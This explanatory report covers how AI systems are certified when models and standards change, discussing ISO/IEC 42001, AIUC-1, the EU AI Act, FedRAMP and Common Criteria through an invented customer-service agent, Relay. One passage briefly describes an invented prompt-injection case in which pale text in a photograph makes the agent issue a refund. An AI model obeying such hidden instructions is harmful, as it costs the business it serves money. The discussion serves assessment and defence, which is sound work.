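# Certifying AI systems against standards that change every few months

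## What an AI certificate says, and what can change after it is issued

An AI certificate is a written statement by an independent body that a named AI system, or the organisation responsible for it, met stated requirements. Companies use certificates to reassure customers who cannot examine a system themselves, and in some industries a law or contract requires one. Certification developed around manufactured goods, which often stay the same for years, but an AI provider can swap a system's underlying model, rewrite its instructions or give it a new tool in an afternoon. Some standards also change often. AIUC-1, a private certification standard launched in July 2025 for AI agents, changes every quarter. Certification schemes can deal with these changes in three main ways: tie the certificate to one version of the system, re-examine only what has changed since the last assessment, or keep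 checking the system while it runs.

### Who writes, who checks and who pays

A standard writer, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the requirements. ISO does not certify firms or issue certificates, so a firm that advertises itself as "ISO certified" holds a certificate from a separate certification body. The certification body examines the provider (the organisation that builds or sells the AI system) and decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which is a public authority. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a single international accreditation organisation replaced the two earlier ones on 1 January 2026. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO advises buyers to check for it. A relying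 party is a buyer, regulator or insurer who acts on the certificate without examining the system.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, defines certification as a statement by a third party, meaning one that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in the thing examined. The vocabulary uses "declaration" for a provider's statement vouching for its own product.

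Providers pay the independent bodies that certify them. The certification body in turn pays the accreditation body, and the relying party usually pays neither. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, lists the rules for certifiers clause by clause. A certification body must show that commercial pressure does not compromise its judgement, and it may not sell AI, security or risk-management consulting to the clients it certifies under the AI standard. Money still affects how certificates are issued. In March 2026 European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, ruled that certifiers had broken the rules on expiry dates by issuing one-year certificates within a three-year cycle, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit.

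Schemes can divide the work of certification differently. Under AIUC-1, an audit firm such as Sensiba tests the agent and writes the report, and AIUC, the company behind the standard, issues the certificate.

### Certifying an organisation, a product or a running service

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it runs its AI work, but not the AI systems themselves. A company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the holders. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that none of this guarantees that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

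According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a single department can qualify for certification, and so can a firm that is not yet fully operational, if it can show that its procedures and governance are in place. Such a firm might have no model behaviour to report. Buyers can easily read more into a certificate than it contains, particularly when its scope mentions products. Suprema, a South Korean maker of access-control equipment, obtained a certificate in July 2026 whose scope covers AI in its BioStation and BioEntry lines. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, noted that the standard concerns how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs.

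Product certification covers the product itself. ISO/IEC 17065 is the rulebook for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Under it, the scope of certification must identify the product, the certification scheme and the standard with its publication date, according to ERA's *Scope of certification*. These certifiers can test behaviour. Under AIUC-1, for example, Sensiba tests agents for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool use and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Such a certificate does not show how the agent behaves on untested inputs or how it will behave after the next update.

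A certificate for a running service also requires repeat checks. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, says on its *AIUC-1 Certification* page that an AIUC-1 certificate is valid for twelve months, provided technical testing takes place at least every three months.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that assessments under the Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, should examine both the product and the organisation. When a system keeps learning, or when nobody can fully inspect its workings, one examination cannot predict its later behaviour, and much depends on how the organisation handles surprises. But an audit of the organisation alone can miss the system entirely. They also want surveillance while the system is in use, because it takes time to see whether a company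 follows its own procedures.

### The parts of a certificate

In an invented example, a company called Norvale sells Relay, a customer-service agent. Relay 4.2 consists of a language model from an outside supplier, Norvale's own prompt, a filter that blocks personal data, and two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds of up to €100. Kestrel Home, an online furniture shop in Ireland, uses Relay to answer customers in English. In January 2026 an auditor tests Relay 4.2 against the 2026-1 edition of a standard for AI agents. On 2 February a certification body issues a twelve-month certificate. Kestrel Home is the relying party. Its purchasing team reads the certificate and runs no tests.

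A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) certifies the AI management system of Automation Anywhere, a California software company, under ISO/IEC 42001.

| Part | Relay (invented product certificate) | Automation Anywhere (A-LIGN's management-system certificate) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The agent Relay | The management system behind the company's AI-based automation products |
| Version and configuration | Relay 4.2, with its model, prompt, filter, settings and two tools | None; the scope mentions Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex and AWS Bedrock, without model versions |
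| Requirements and edition | The agent standard, edition 2026-1 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, with a dated list of applicable controls |
| Evidence and its date | Tests in January 2026 | No audit evidence; the list of controls dates from 4 June 2025 |
| Period of validity | 2 February 2026 to 1 February 2027 | 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 |

Automation Anywhere could replace every model it uses before October 2028 and its certificate would still be accurate. This is deliberate, since the text disclaims any suggestion that the company's products or services are certified, and the rules for such certificates require a notice that the certificate does not authorise product labels.

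The AI Act requires a more detailed certificate where it mandates an outside assessment. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, the assessing body must include in the certificate any conditions on its validity and the data needed to identify the system. The wording leaves unclear whether a product name is enough or whether the data must specify the model, the prompt and the settings.

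Evidence is the part that relying parties see least. Under the rules for management-system certifiers, anything the client or the certifier does not make public stays confidential, so a buyer normally reads the conclusion without the audit report. The evidence is also older than the certificate, because the certifier decides after the audit and may not date the certificate earlier than that decision. Relay's tests are already some weeks old when Kestrel Home first reads about them. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity such as a certificate gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

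### Four ways the claim goes out of date

The certification body has vouched that Relay 4.2 met edition 2026-1 on 2 February 2026. If the auditor made no mistake, that will always be true. Kestrel Home's purchasing team has to decide whether to keep using the agent, so it needs to know whether Relay meets the current edition. It did on 2 February, but that can change at any time, because Relay may be updated or a new edition may replace 2026-1.

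The most obvious way for a certificate to become out of date is for the system to change. In April the supplier withdraws the model inside Relay, and Norvale moves to its successor. Norvale might also raise the refund limit to €500, which would leave the model weights unchanged but greatly increase what a mistake could cost. Leading developers now release new models several times a year, while management system auditors return much less often. The rules require a surveillance audit, a repeat check while the certificate is in force, at least once a calendar year except in the year of recertification. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025. A provider that changed models every four months would use three between yearly audits and nine over a three-year certificate.

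Between audits, the certifier depends on what the client reports. The general rules in NABCB's checklist require a client to report, without delay, anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples given are changes in ownership, key staff, sites and scope, and major changes to the management system and its processes. They do not include a new model, though a certifier could decide that it counts. Responsibility is even less clear when the model comes from another company. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international group of experts, says auditors have no well-developed scheme for determining which company in the supply chain is responsible for which claim.

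The deployment can change while the software stays the same. In June Kestrel Home opens a German shop and lets Relay 4.2 answer in German. The auditor tested English conversations about Irish orders, so the results may not carry over. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports practitioners' accounts that extensions to new regions or processes frequently failed and companies had to roll the models back, because the data missed local idiom or locally common diseases. Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them, and an assessor who watches only for software updates would miss this. The grocery service Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic altered how people shopped.

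The standard can also change. In July, a new edition of the agent standard requires human approval for every refund above €50. Relay 4.2 has no such step, so it does not meet the current edition, although it is as safe as it was in June and the dated sentence is still true. Certifiers of management systems must notify clients of changed requirements and verify that each client complies, which takes time. Until they finish, two valid certificates to the same standard can be based on different requirements.

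Finally, a new attack can appear even when the system, the deployment and the standard have not changed. In September a researcher discovers that pale text inside a photograph of a damaged chair makes Relay issue a refund. The effect on the certificate depends on how the requirement is worded. If the requirement was to pass a listed set of tests, Relay still passes them, and the certificate is still true but less useful. If the requirement was to resist prompt injection, the certificate was wrong from the start, because the weakness already existed in February, though nobody knew of it. A rule that requires reassessment whenever something changes would not help, because Norvale has no change to report.

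Such surprises can also arise without an attacker. Brecker and colleagues describe a healthcare system that inferred illnesses from people's steps. It did well in testing, but was later used on a person with a rare illness that affected movement in a different way. The developers at first blamed the hardware.

### How reliable assessments of changing systems are

Brecker and colleagues use the word "impermanence" for the tendency of AI systems to change by accident, through updates or by design. They interviewed 26 people (14 technical specialists, eight researchers and four assessors) between August and November 2022 and identified eight ways in which impermanence weakens an assessment. Several concern the assessor's tools. Assessors struggle to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, often cannot explain what a retrained system has learned, and cannot test for future conditions for which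 no data exists yet. Interviewees also said that checking only the altered part is often not enough, since new training data can affect behaviour anywhere in the system.

Brecker and colleagues advise against giving certificates a fixed validity period, such as three years, that ignores the particular system. They also reject the usual assumption that a certificate stays valid as long as nobody substantially alters the system, because a failure like Instacart's can happen without any alteration. They would set the period case by case and monitor the system's incoming data and surroundings as well as its software.

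This is expert testimony from 26 interviewees, only four of whom were assessors, and the study did not measure how often certified systems later fell out of conformity. The interviews also predate the spread of agents like Relay, so they mostly discuss systems that learn from new data in operation or that their owners retrain, whereas the largest change to Relay is made by its model supplier. The case against fixed periods still applies to Relay, because a calendar does not track any of the things that make the claim false. It is less clear what should replace fixed periods. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers consistent performance when a provider retrains a model or changes the technology beneath it.

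Interviewees told Brecker and colleagues, however, that monitoring tools were expensive enough to make some uses of AI unprofitable. That judgement dates from 2022 and may no longer hold. They also said that organisations typically avoid retraining for fear of unwanted changes, and avoid continuously learning systems because they lack the time and budget to reassess them. Freezing a system keeps it identical to the one the auditor saw, but leaves it exposed to new customers, products and attacks without any updates since the test.

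## How AI standards are revised and which edition a certificate refers to

How far a certificate falls behind its standard depends on how often new editions appear, how long the certificate lasts and when existing holders must meet a new one. AIUC-1 gets a new edition every quarter, and its certificates last a year. ISO/IEC 42001 has had only one edition, published in 2023, and its certificates last three years.

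### AIUC-1's quarterly releases

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes AIUC-1 with input from outsiders and publishes a change history alongside it. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders behind the standard. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, by Limebear of ElevenLabs, says that the company helps shape the requirements for voice agents. ElevenLabs also holds an AIUC-1 certificate. Neither account mentions a vote, whereas at ISO national standards bodies vote on each draft.

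AIUC issues the certificates, runs technical tests and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. That would give the company a reason to tighten the standard when a new attack appears, although new requirements can also give it more testing to sell.

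The standard has two layers. A requirement states an aim, such as restricting unsafe tool calls, and controls are the measures a company takes to meet it. Limebear counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. In July 2026, AIUC responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company can show that it authorises and validates the agent's tools, limits the rate or value of transactions and keeps records of tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, meaning it is optional. If a later edition made human approval compulsory, an agent that passed in the previous quarter could fail even if the wording of the requirement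 stayed the same.

Reportedly, the first release of 2026 changed 26 requirements, the second changed 14 requirements and 23 controls, and the 15 July release changed 8 requirements and 41 controls. If Limebear's total describes the July edition, that release changed nearly a third of the controls. According to an online wiki on AI security, the second release focused on agent permissions, third-party risk and the security of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools.

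Such counts are a poor guide to how much work a release creates, because a difficult new requirement and a change of wording each count as one change. In the first quarter, AIUC merged a requirement to document approvals of system changes (E007) into one on accountability (E004). A company that already documented those approvals may have had little to do, but an audit report that lists E007 now refers to a retired number. AIUC also merged a requirement to share transparency reports (E014) into one on documenting transparency policy (E017), and it lists the evidence for E017 as optional.

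The quarterly retests cover much less than the annual audit. In the July edition, five requirements call for outside testing at least every three months: harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool calls. AIUC also tests resistance to adversarial attack, although the summary of that requirement gives no interval. Auditors check the full set of technical and legal controls once a year, according to Limebear. A company's data-retention policy or plan for handling a security breach could therefore go twelve months without an outside check. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

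The deadline for existing certificate holders to meet a new requirement is less clear. AIUC's July description mentions recurring technical evaluations and annual reassessment but gives no deadline for adopting a new edition. Limebear writes that AIUC may update the standard each quarter and certify agents against the new threats. This could mean that new tests apply from the next quarterly retest and new policies from the next annual audit, or that both apply only from the annual audit. The two interpretations can differ by nine months or more, so a buyer who cares about a particular requirement should ask AIUC or the vendor which edition each part of the evidence is based on. Fin, also a certificate holder, tells buyers to confirm the edition, and AIUC suggests that assurance records should identify the version of the criteria and the date and scope of testing.

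A new edition can also come out while a new applicant is being assessed. Certification takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear. An eight-week assessment that begins on a random day in a 13-week quarter has about a 60% chance of running across a release date. The scheme therefore needs a rule on whether the edition in force at the start or the end of the assessment applies.

### The slower cycle of ISO/IEC 42001

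ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and a review can leave the text unchanged. Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued so far refers to the same edition. According to startiso's training guide *Module 5*, yearly surveillance audits take place roughly 9 to 12 months and 21 to 24 months after certification, followed by a recertification audit before the three-year certificate expires. At its present pace, AIUC-1 would go through twelve editions in those three years.

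ISO/IEC 42001 can change slowly because it covers how a company manages AI. A requirement to assess risks still makes sense when the risks are new, whereas a list of attacks to test against soon becomes outdated. But two companies can meet the same edition with very different tests, and a company can meet it for years without anyone outside checking for a newly discovered attack. A buyer who sees that the 2023 edition is still current can't tell from that how recent the company's own tests are.

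### Dated and undated references

A certificate, contract or law can refer to a standard with or without a date. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", means only that edition. An undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001", means the latest edition, including any amendments, under the ISO/IEC drafting rules. When the standard changes, a dated reference still means the old edition until somebody updates the document that contains it. If the reference is undated, the obligation changes even though the document doesn't, and the people bound by it have to notice.

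Dated references to AIUC-1 already exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compared its own AI controls with "AIUC-1 (Q2 2026)" and found a full gap for 104 of 247 controls, a partial gap for 73 and none for 70. The July release changed 41 of AIUC-1's controls, so some of those results may no longer hold. The wiki that describes the second-quarter release instead ties the highest level of its maturity model to the latest edition, calling for a company "certified against the most recent quarterly refresh". A company could reach that level in June and lose it with the July release, even if nothing at the company had changed.

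Kestrel Home, the invented furniture shop, has to choose which edition of the agent standard to specify in its contract with Norvale for the agent Relay. If the contract requires a certificate to edition 2026-1, Norvale meets that requirement all year. If it requires a certificate to "the current edition", Norvale could be in breach on the day a new edition appears, before any certifier could examine Relay under it.

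US federal agencies normally have to use dated references when they make a private standard binding through incorporation by reference, which means citing the standard in a regulation instead of copying it out. Federal rules limit the incorporation to only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved. Otherwise a private organisation could change the law by publishing a new edition, without the public notice and comment that a regulation usually requires. People bound by the law also need to know which text applies.

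Congress has made exceptions, such as the one for toy safety. When ASTM, a US standards organisation, revises its toy safety standard, the new edition becomes mandatory 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission objects. This keeps the law closer to current practice while letting a public body stop a bad revision.

A standard that cites a fixed edition of another standard can become outdated. FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data), cites the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. ISO and IEC published a newer edition in 2025, but that did not change what FIPS 140-3 requires.

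### The AI Act and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disputes this presumption of conformity has to produce evidence against it. A provider may ignore the standard, but then has to show by other means that the system complies.

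The presumption of conformity starts when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It applies only to the edition cited there, so a newer edition gives no presumption until the Commission cites it too. EN 18286:2026, for example, covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers and, like ISO/IEC 42001, applies to the organisation rather than the AI system. A provider that wants to rely on it should check the Official Journal for the citation, its date and any parts that the Commission has excluded.

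The standards were still unfinished when the Act set its original dates, and their late arrival has led the EU to give providers more time to apply them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

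Where the Act requires an outside assessment, Article 44 allows certificates of up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in those regulated products. The assessing body may extend them for further periods after a reassessment. The four-year limit mainly affects biometric systems, because providers of most Annex III systems do their own assessments.

Unlike an AIUC-1 certificate, an AI Act certificate confirms that a system meets the Act's own requirements, and following the harmonised standard is one way to show this. If the Commission replaces the cited edition in the second year of a four-year certificate, the certificate may still be true because the legal requirements have not changed. But once the old edition no longer gives a presumption of conformity, the provider has to adopt the new edition or show compliance another way. The certificate's expiry date does not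 show when this happens.

### FedRAMP's fixed term and its amendments

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June of that year and decided to keep them in force until the end of 2028. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) promised "one stable ruleset" and made it mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027, including services certified under Rev5, the older of the programme's two certification paths. Rev5 will accept no new applications after 11 June 2027.

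The fixed term has not stopped amendments. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) lists twelve releases between 25 June and 1 December 2026, and FedRAMP moved to a monthly schedule in November. FedRAMP says it keeps changes to a minimum. Most of the entries correct typing errors, broken links or data formats, but a few changed what a provider has to do.

In September FedRAMP extended the grace period for four rules on Rev5 certification packages by six months, to 1 July 2027. In October it changed a rule on security metrics from MUST to SHOULD for Class B, one of its four certification classes. Under FedRAMP's definitions, a provider that breaks a MUST can be denied certification, but it may depart from a SHOULD if it weighs the consequences and documents its decision. FedRAMP described the release containing this change as "typos and convenience only". In November it tightened the Class A requirements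 by adding a rule on documenting key security indicators, the measurable outcomes that its newer path, 20x, relies on.

In a July amendment, FedRAMP replaced a dated reference with an undated one. Some guidance on identity checks had cited NIST SP 800-63-3, a specific edition of the US standards agency's guidelines. It now cites "the most recent NIST Digital Identity Guidelines", so NIST can change that part of the guidance without FedRAMP publishing anything.

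FedRAMP amends its "Consolidated Rules for 2026" during their fixed term, so a certificate that cites only that title leaves some doubt about the exact requirements. Citing the release number, such as 2026.10.08.01, would remove that doubt. The amendments are small compared with replacing the whole ruleset, so the core of the rules stays stable until a known end date that providers can plan around. A careful reader can reconstruct the amendments from the changelog.

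### What happens to certificates already issued

When a new edition appears, the scheme owner can apply the new requirements to existing certificates immediately, after a grace period or at each holder's next audit, or it can honour old certificates until they expire. Many schemes combine these approaches.

Changing a standard with immediate effect works best when the change demands little of certificate holders. In February 2024 ISO added a sentence to many of its management-system standards requiring organisations to consider whether climate change is relevant to them. The accreditation organisations allowed no transition period, and certifiers did not have to reissue certificates, because the edition year stayed the same. If a change requiring new software or staff took effect immediately, holders would fall out of conformity, and certifiers could not examine them all at once.

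A grace period gives everyone a date to work towards. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) revises the rules of its certification programme every spring, with effect from June. In its bulletin, AISC (2025) told holders that auditors would start issuing corrective action requests under the new text on 15 June. The transition for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, was much longer. Holders had three years, until 31 October 2025, to move from the 2013 edition to the 2022 edition.

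Applying new rules at each holder's next audit spreads the work out but gives holders different deadlines. It also requires an exact definition of "next". FedRAMP at first applied some new rules to the first independent assessment *completed* after a given date. On 25 June, two days after the changelog begins, it changed this to the first assessment *started* after the date, so that the rules could not change during an assessment.

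A scheme can also treat new products differently from old ones. UL Solutions, a US product-safety certifier, sets an effective date after which it certifies new products only to the new edition. This works for products like toasters, whose designs stay the same for years, but a scheme for AI agents would first have to decide when an updated system counts as a new product.

The switch from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 shows how several of these approaches can be combined. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and a year later the validation programme, which NIST runs with Canada's cybersecurity agency, began accepting modules for testing under it. By April 2022 the programme had stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2. FIPS 140-2 certificates could run for their normal five years, but no later than 21 September 2026. A FIPS 140-2 certificate issued in 2023 therefore lasts about three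 years instead of five.

After that date, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates belong on a historical list. Agencies may keep using the listed modules in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not choose them for new ones. The transition took seven years from the day the new standard took effect. At its current quarterly pace, AIUC-1 would publish 28 editions in that time, so a scheme releasing that often would have dozens of editions in use at once if each had a transition this long.

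### Relay's year under four transition rules

Suppose that a new edition of the invented agent standard comes out on the first day of each quarter. Relay's certificate to edition 2026-1 expires on 1 February 2027. The July edition, 2026-3, adds a requirement for human approval of refunds above €50. Relay already meets all the other new requirements. To isolate the effect of the standard, assume that Relay changes only when a new edition requires it, and that Norvale does only what the rules require.

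The table shows which edition Relay's certificate refers to in each quarter. Under the grace-period rule, a certificate to an old edition remains acceptable for six months after the next edition comes out. Under the next-retest rule, the certifier applies the current edition at each retest, in late April, July and October.

| Transition rule | February–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | Refund approval needed from |
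|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 2026-1 | 2026-2 | None until Norvale adds the approval step, then 2026-3 | 2026-4 | 1 July 2026 |
| Six-month grace period | 2026-1 | 2026-1 | 2026-1 | 2026-2 | 1 January 2027 |
| Next quarterly retest | 2026-1 | 2026-1, then 2026-2 | 2026-2, then 2026-3 | 2026-3, then 2026-4 | Late July 2026 |
| Honoured to expiry | 2026-1 | 2026-1 | 2026-1 | 2026-1 | 2 February 2027 |

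Immediate effect keeps the certificate closest to the standard, but the first row is based on a certifier confirming conformity on the day each edition appears. In practice, that would take days or weeks. If the certificate stayed in force during that time, it would cover requirements that nobody had checked. If the certifier suspended it, Kestrel Home would have an uncertified supplier every quarter, even when Relay already met the new text.

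The six-month grace period avoids those gaps, but it is longer than the time between editions, so the transitions overlap. In August, certificates to 2026-1, 2026-2 and 2026-3 are all acceptable. Norvale can stay on 2026-1 until the end of September and then move to 2026-2, which is by then two editions behind, so it does not need the approval step until January. A scheme could prevent this by requiring anyone who changes edition to adopt the newest one, which would bring the approval step forward to 1 October.

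Under the next-retest rule, the approval step takes effect within a month of publication. But if the retests cover only behaviour, as AIUC-1's quarterly tests largely do, different parts of the certificate refer to different editions. From late July, Relay's tool-call tests would follow 2026-3, while its policies on data and security breaches would have been audited only under 2026-1. Listing separate dates for the tests and the policy audit would show this difference, which a single edition number would hide.

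Honouring certificates to expiry is the simplest rule to run, and it gives Norvale a full year of certainty. But it lets Relay issue €100 refunds without human approval for seven months after the standard prohibits this, and by January 2027 the certificate is four editions behind. Waiting for the next annual audit has much the same effect for a one-year certificate, but not for a longer one. If Relay had a three-year certificate with yearly audits, applying new editions at the next audit would bring in the approval step in early 2027, whereas honouring the certificate to expiry would delay it until February 2029.

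## Certificates tied to one version of a system

A version-pinned certificate covers only the exact version and configuration that the assessor examined, so it does not extend to the system after the provider changes it. The longest-running example is Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smartcards and operating systems. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, and in the United States they partly determine which products agencies may buy for national security systems.

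### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security claims. Vendors often base it on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for their type of product. The security target also defines the target of evaluation, the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. The laboratory accepts the vendor's stated assumptions about everything outside that part.

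The boundary of an evaluation can leave out a lot. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, where many buyers would expect an attack.

An accredited laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, then sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions. The resulting settings are the evaluated configuration. Patel (2026), who worked as an evaluator at a US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, describes a typical job in *SoK* as unboxing a router, working through the setup guide, sending the router invalid credentials and recording the network traffic to see whether it rejected them for the right reason. The laboratory also searches public sources for known flaws and tries to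 exploit any that might apply. It sends a detailed, confidential report to a national certification body, which reviews the work, issues the certificate and publishes the security target with a summary report.

The certificate shows only that one version, in one configuration, met the claims in its security target when the laboratory examined it. It doesn't cover features outside the boundary, other settings or the next release. Mariia Bakhtina, a Masaryk University researcher interviewed in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), expects a buyer to start by looking for the exact product name and version, the evaluated configuration and whatever the vendor declared out of scope. This first step can take a newcomer more than an hour.

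### What the precision buys

A second laboratory that knows the version, the settings and the claims can rebuild the same setup and repeat a disputed test. If the certificate named only "the router", two laboratories could get different results without either making a mistake. But outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, because laboratories keep their steps, tools and results confidential. Janovsky and colleagues recommend automating at least some tests and publishing the results.

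Pinning also makes it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong. The vendor has to ship the build the laboratory examined, and the operator has to keep it in the evaluated configuration. If an attacker gets in through a feature the operator switched on against the instructions, the certificate did not cover that setup. If the attack works on the certified version with the certified settings, the next step is to check whether the flaw lay inside the evaluation boundary and whether the laboratory should have found it.

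Operators can easily take a device out of its evaluated configuration without noticing. Patel describes settings that disappear when a device restarts, and instructions for the certified mode in a separate supplement that administrators may never read. An administrator might also enable an old encryption method for one customer and forget to turn it off. Patel's main remedy is a command that reports whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. The study is one evaluator's account, supported by public documents, and does not estimate how common these problems are.

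### The patch dilemma

When a vendor releases a security fix for a certified product, operators who install it are no longer running the certified version, because the laboratory never examined the patched one. Those who don't install it keep the certificate, but also a flaw that attackers may now know about.

Relay would face the same problem in September, when the photograph attack on its refunds is discovered. Suppose Relay is still at version 4.2 and Norvale can block the attack within a day by changing the filter. The repaired agent would be version 4.3, but the certificate is for 4.2. If Kestrel Home's contract requires the certified version, Norvale must either break the contract or leave the shop open to fraud. Kestrel Home would almost certainly be better off with the fix, so here the certificate discourages the safer choice.

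Common Criteria has a set of procedures, called assurance continuity, for extending a certificate to a changed product without repeating the whole evaluation. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets them out. The developer tests the changed product and writes an impact analysis report, which describes each change, the evidence it affects and its effect on security. The certification body reviews the report and decides whether the effect is minor or major. For a minor change, it adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short maintenance report, usually without new laboratory tests. For a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing whatever earlier results still apply, and the certification body then issues a new certificate.

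Maintenance covers only the effect of the changes. It gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate, so a version added to the listing last month may rest on a vulnerability analysis from three years ago. To update that analysis for an unchanged product, the vendor has to request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory checks again whether the product resists current attacks.

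The procedures have changed too. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, now works from a February 2024 version of the requirements, according to its *Assurance Continuity* (2025). A new edition of Common Criteria also replaced version 3.1 and put a time limit on continuity for older certificates. Under the transition rules on the Common Criteria Portal, the scheme's official website, vendors can start continuity work on a version 3.1 evaluation only within two years of the initial certification. A vendor that froze its product to keep its certificate could still lose the easiest way to update that certificate.

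### Patches under the EU scheme

EUCC, the EU's version of Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025, and its certificates normally last up to five years. The European Commission's regulation requires holders to ensure that products sold under a certificate are "strictly identical" to the certified product, but it lets a vendor have its patching procedure assessed in advance. During the original evaluation, the laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as described and that patches outside the target of evaluation cannot weaken the security inside it. The vendor may then release certain patches before dealing with the certificate, but must take the required step within five working days.

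| What the patch does | What the vendor does within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the target of evaluation | Reports the patch to the certification body | Stays the same |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Sends the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body acts on issuing a new version |
| Fixes a confirmed flaw with critical effects on security | Sends the patch for re-evaluation, and may deploy it meanwhile | The certification body starts certification work |

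The last row largely resolves the dilemma for the worst flaws, because customers get the fix while the laboratory is still working. But a major change that fixes a newly discovered, non-critical flaw has to go through the ordinary review. A fix for Relay's refund trick could easily fall into this category, since losing €100 at a time is costly to a shop but might not count as critical. That judgement would change if an attacker could repeat the trick hundreds of times, so the vendor and the laboratory would need to agree early on how to measure the harm.

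*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) left these patch rules in place but tightened the surrounding ones. Its recitals give fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which should lead to re-evaluation. The European Commission reasons that even a small bug fix can have unpredictable effects, though this seems harsh on a vendor that is making its product safer. The regulation also requires certification reports to list the version number of every evaluated component and the settings used in testing, which makes it easier for buyers to compare the certified product with the one on offer.

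### Weekly releases

Common Criteria evaluations take months or years and often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If an evaluation takes six months and the vendor releases a new version every week, the certificate is about 26 versions behind when it is issued. An AIUC-1 certification takes four to eight weeks, so at that release rate its certificate would still be four to eight versions behind. Assurance continuity could in theory keep the certificate current, but someone would have to write and review an impact report every week.

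A company that owns a router can choose to stay on the certified version, but customers of a cloud service all use whatever version the vendor is running that day. The vendor decides for all of them whether to patch or keep the certified version, and they may not hear about the decision.

Patel discusses two alternatives and considers neither ready for use. A scheme could certify the process that produces the releases and test a sample of them, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. In Relay, the core might be the ordinary program code that enforces the €100 refund limit. Norvale could leave that code untouched for a year while it updates the prompt and the model. If the core were certified, Kestrel Home could be confident that no single refund would exceed €100, but the certificate would not cover whether Relay invents a returns policy.

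### What happened to certified products

In a 2024 journal article, Janovsky and colleagues measured how often disclosed flaws affect certified products. They collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, then wrote software that compared the certified products' names, vendors and versions with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. The team left smartcards out of its vulnerability analysis because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

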